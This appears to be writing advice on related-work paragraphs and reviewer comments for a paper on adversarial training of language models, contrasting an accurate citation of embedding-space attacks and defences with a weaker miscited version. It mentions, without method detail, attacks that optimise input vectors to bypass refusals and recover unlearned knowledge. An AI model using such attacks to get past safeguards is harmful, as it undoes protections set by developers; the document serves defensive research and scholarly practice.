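> Schwinn and colleagues (2024) optimise a language model's input vectors directly to bypass its refusals and recover unlearned knowledge. Xhonneux and colleagues (2024) train models against small perturbations of the input embeddings. We perturb hidden layers instead, and compare the two methods on the same data with equal tuning. We test only text attacks, so our results do not show that the model would resist a user who can set its input vectors.

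This takes about 75 words. It keeps the attack separate from the training method, describes how the new method differs from CAT, and identifies the claim the paper isn't making. It is honest only if the paper contains the comparison. Authors who haven't run it should replace that clause with a reason to expect deeper layers to help.

A weaker version might look like this:

Schwinn et al. (2024) and Xhonneux et al. (2024) improved the robustness of language models by perturbing their embeddings. Latent adversarial training later extended this idea to hidden layers, which makes models robust to a more general class of attacks.

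It cites the same papers, so a reviewer who checked only the reference list would find nothing missing. But Schwinn and colleagues attack models rather than make them more robust. The word "later" also repeats the mistake about dates, because Casper and colleagues published before CAT.

The claim about "a more general class of attacks" is the most serious problem, because robustness to small perturbations at a hidden layer carries over to the embeddings only under certain conditions. The passage also omits which attacks the models resist.

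A reviewer could write, "CAT trains against the same kind of targeted perturbation at the embedding layer. Please compare your method with it, or explain why you expect a deeper layer to work better, and state whether your robustness claim covers users who can set the input vectors." This comment identifies the earlier work and the mechanism it shares with the submission, as NeurIPS asks, and the authors can answer most of it without changing their method.
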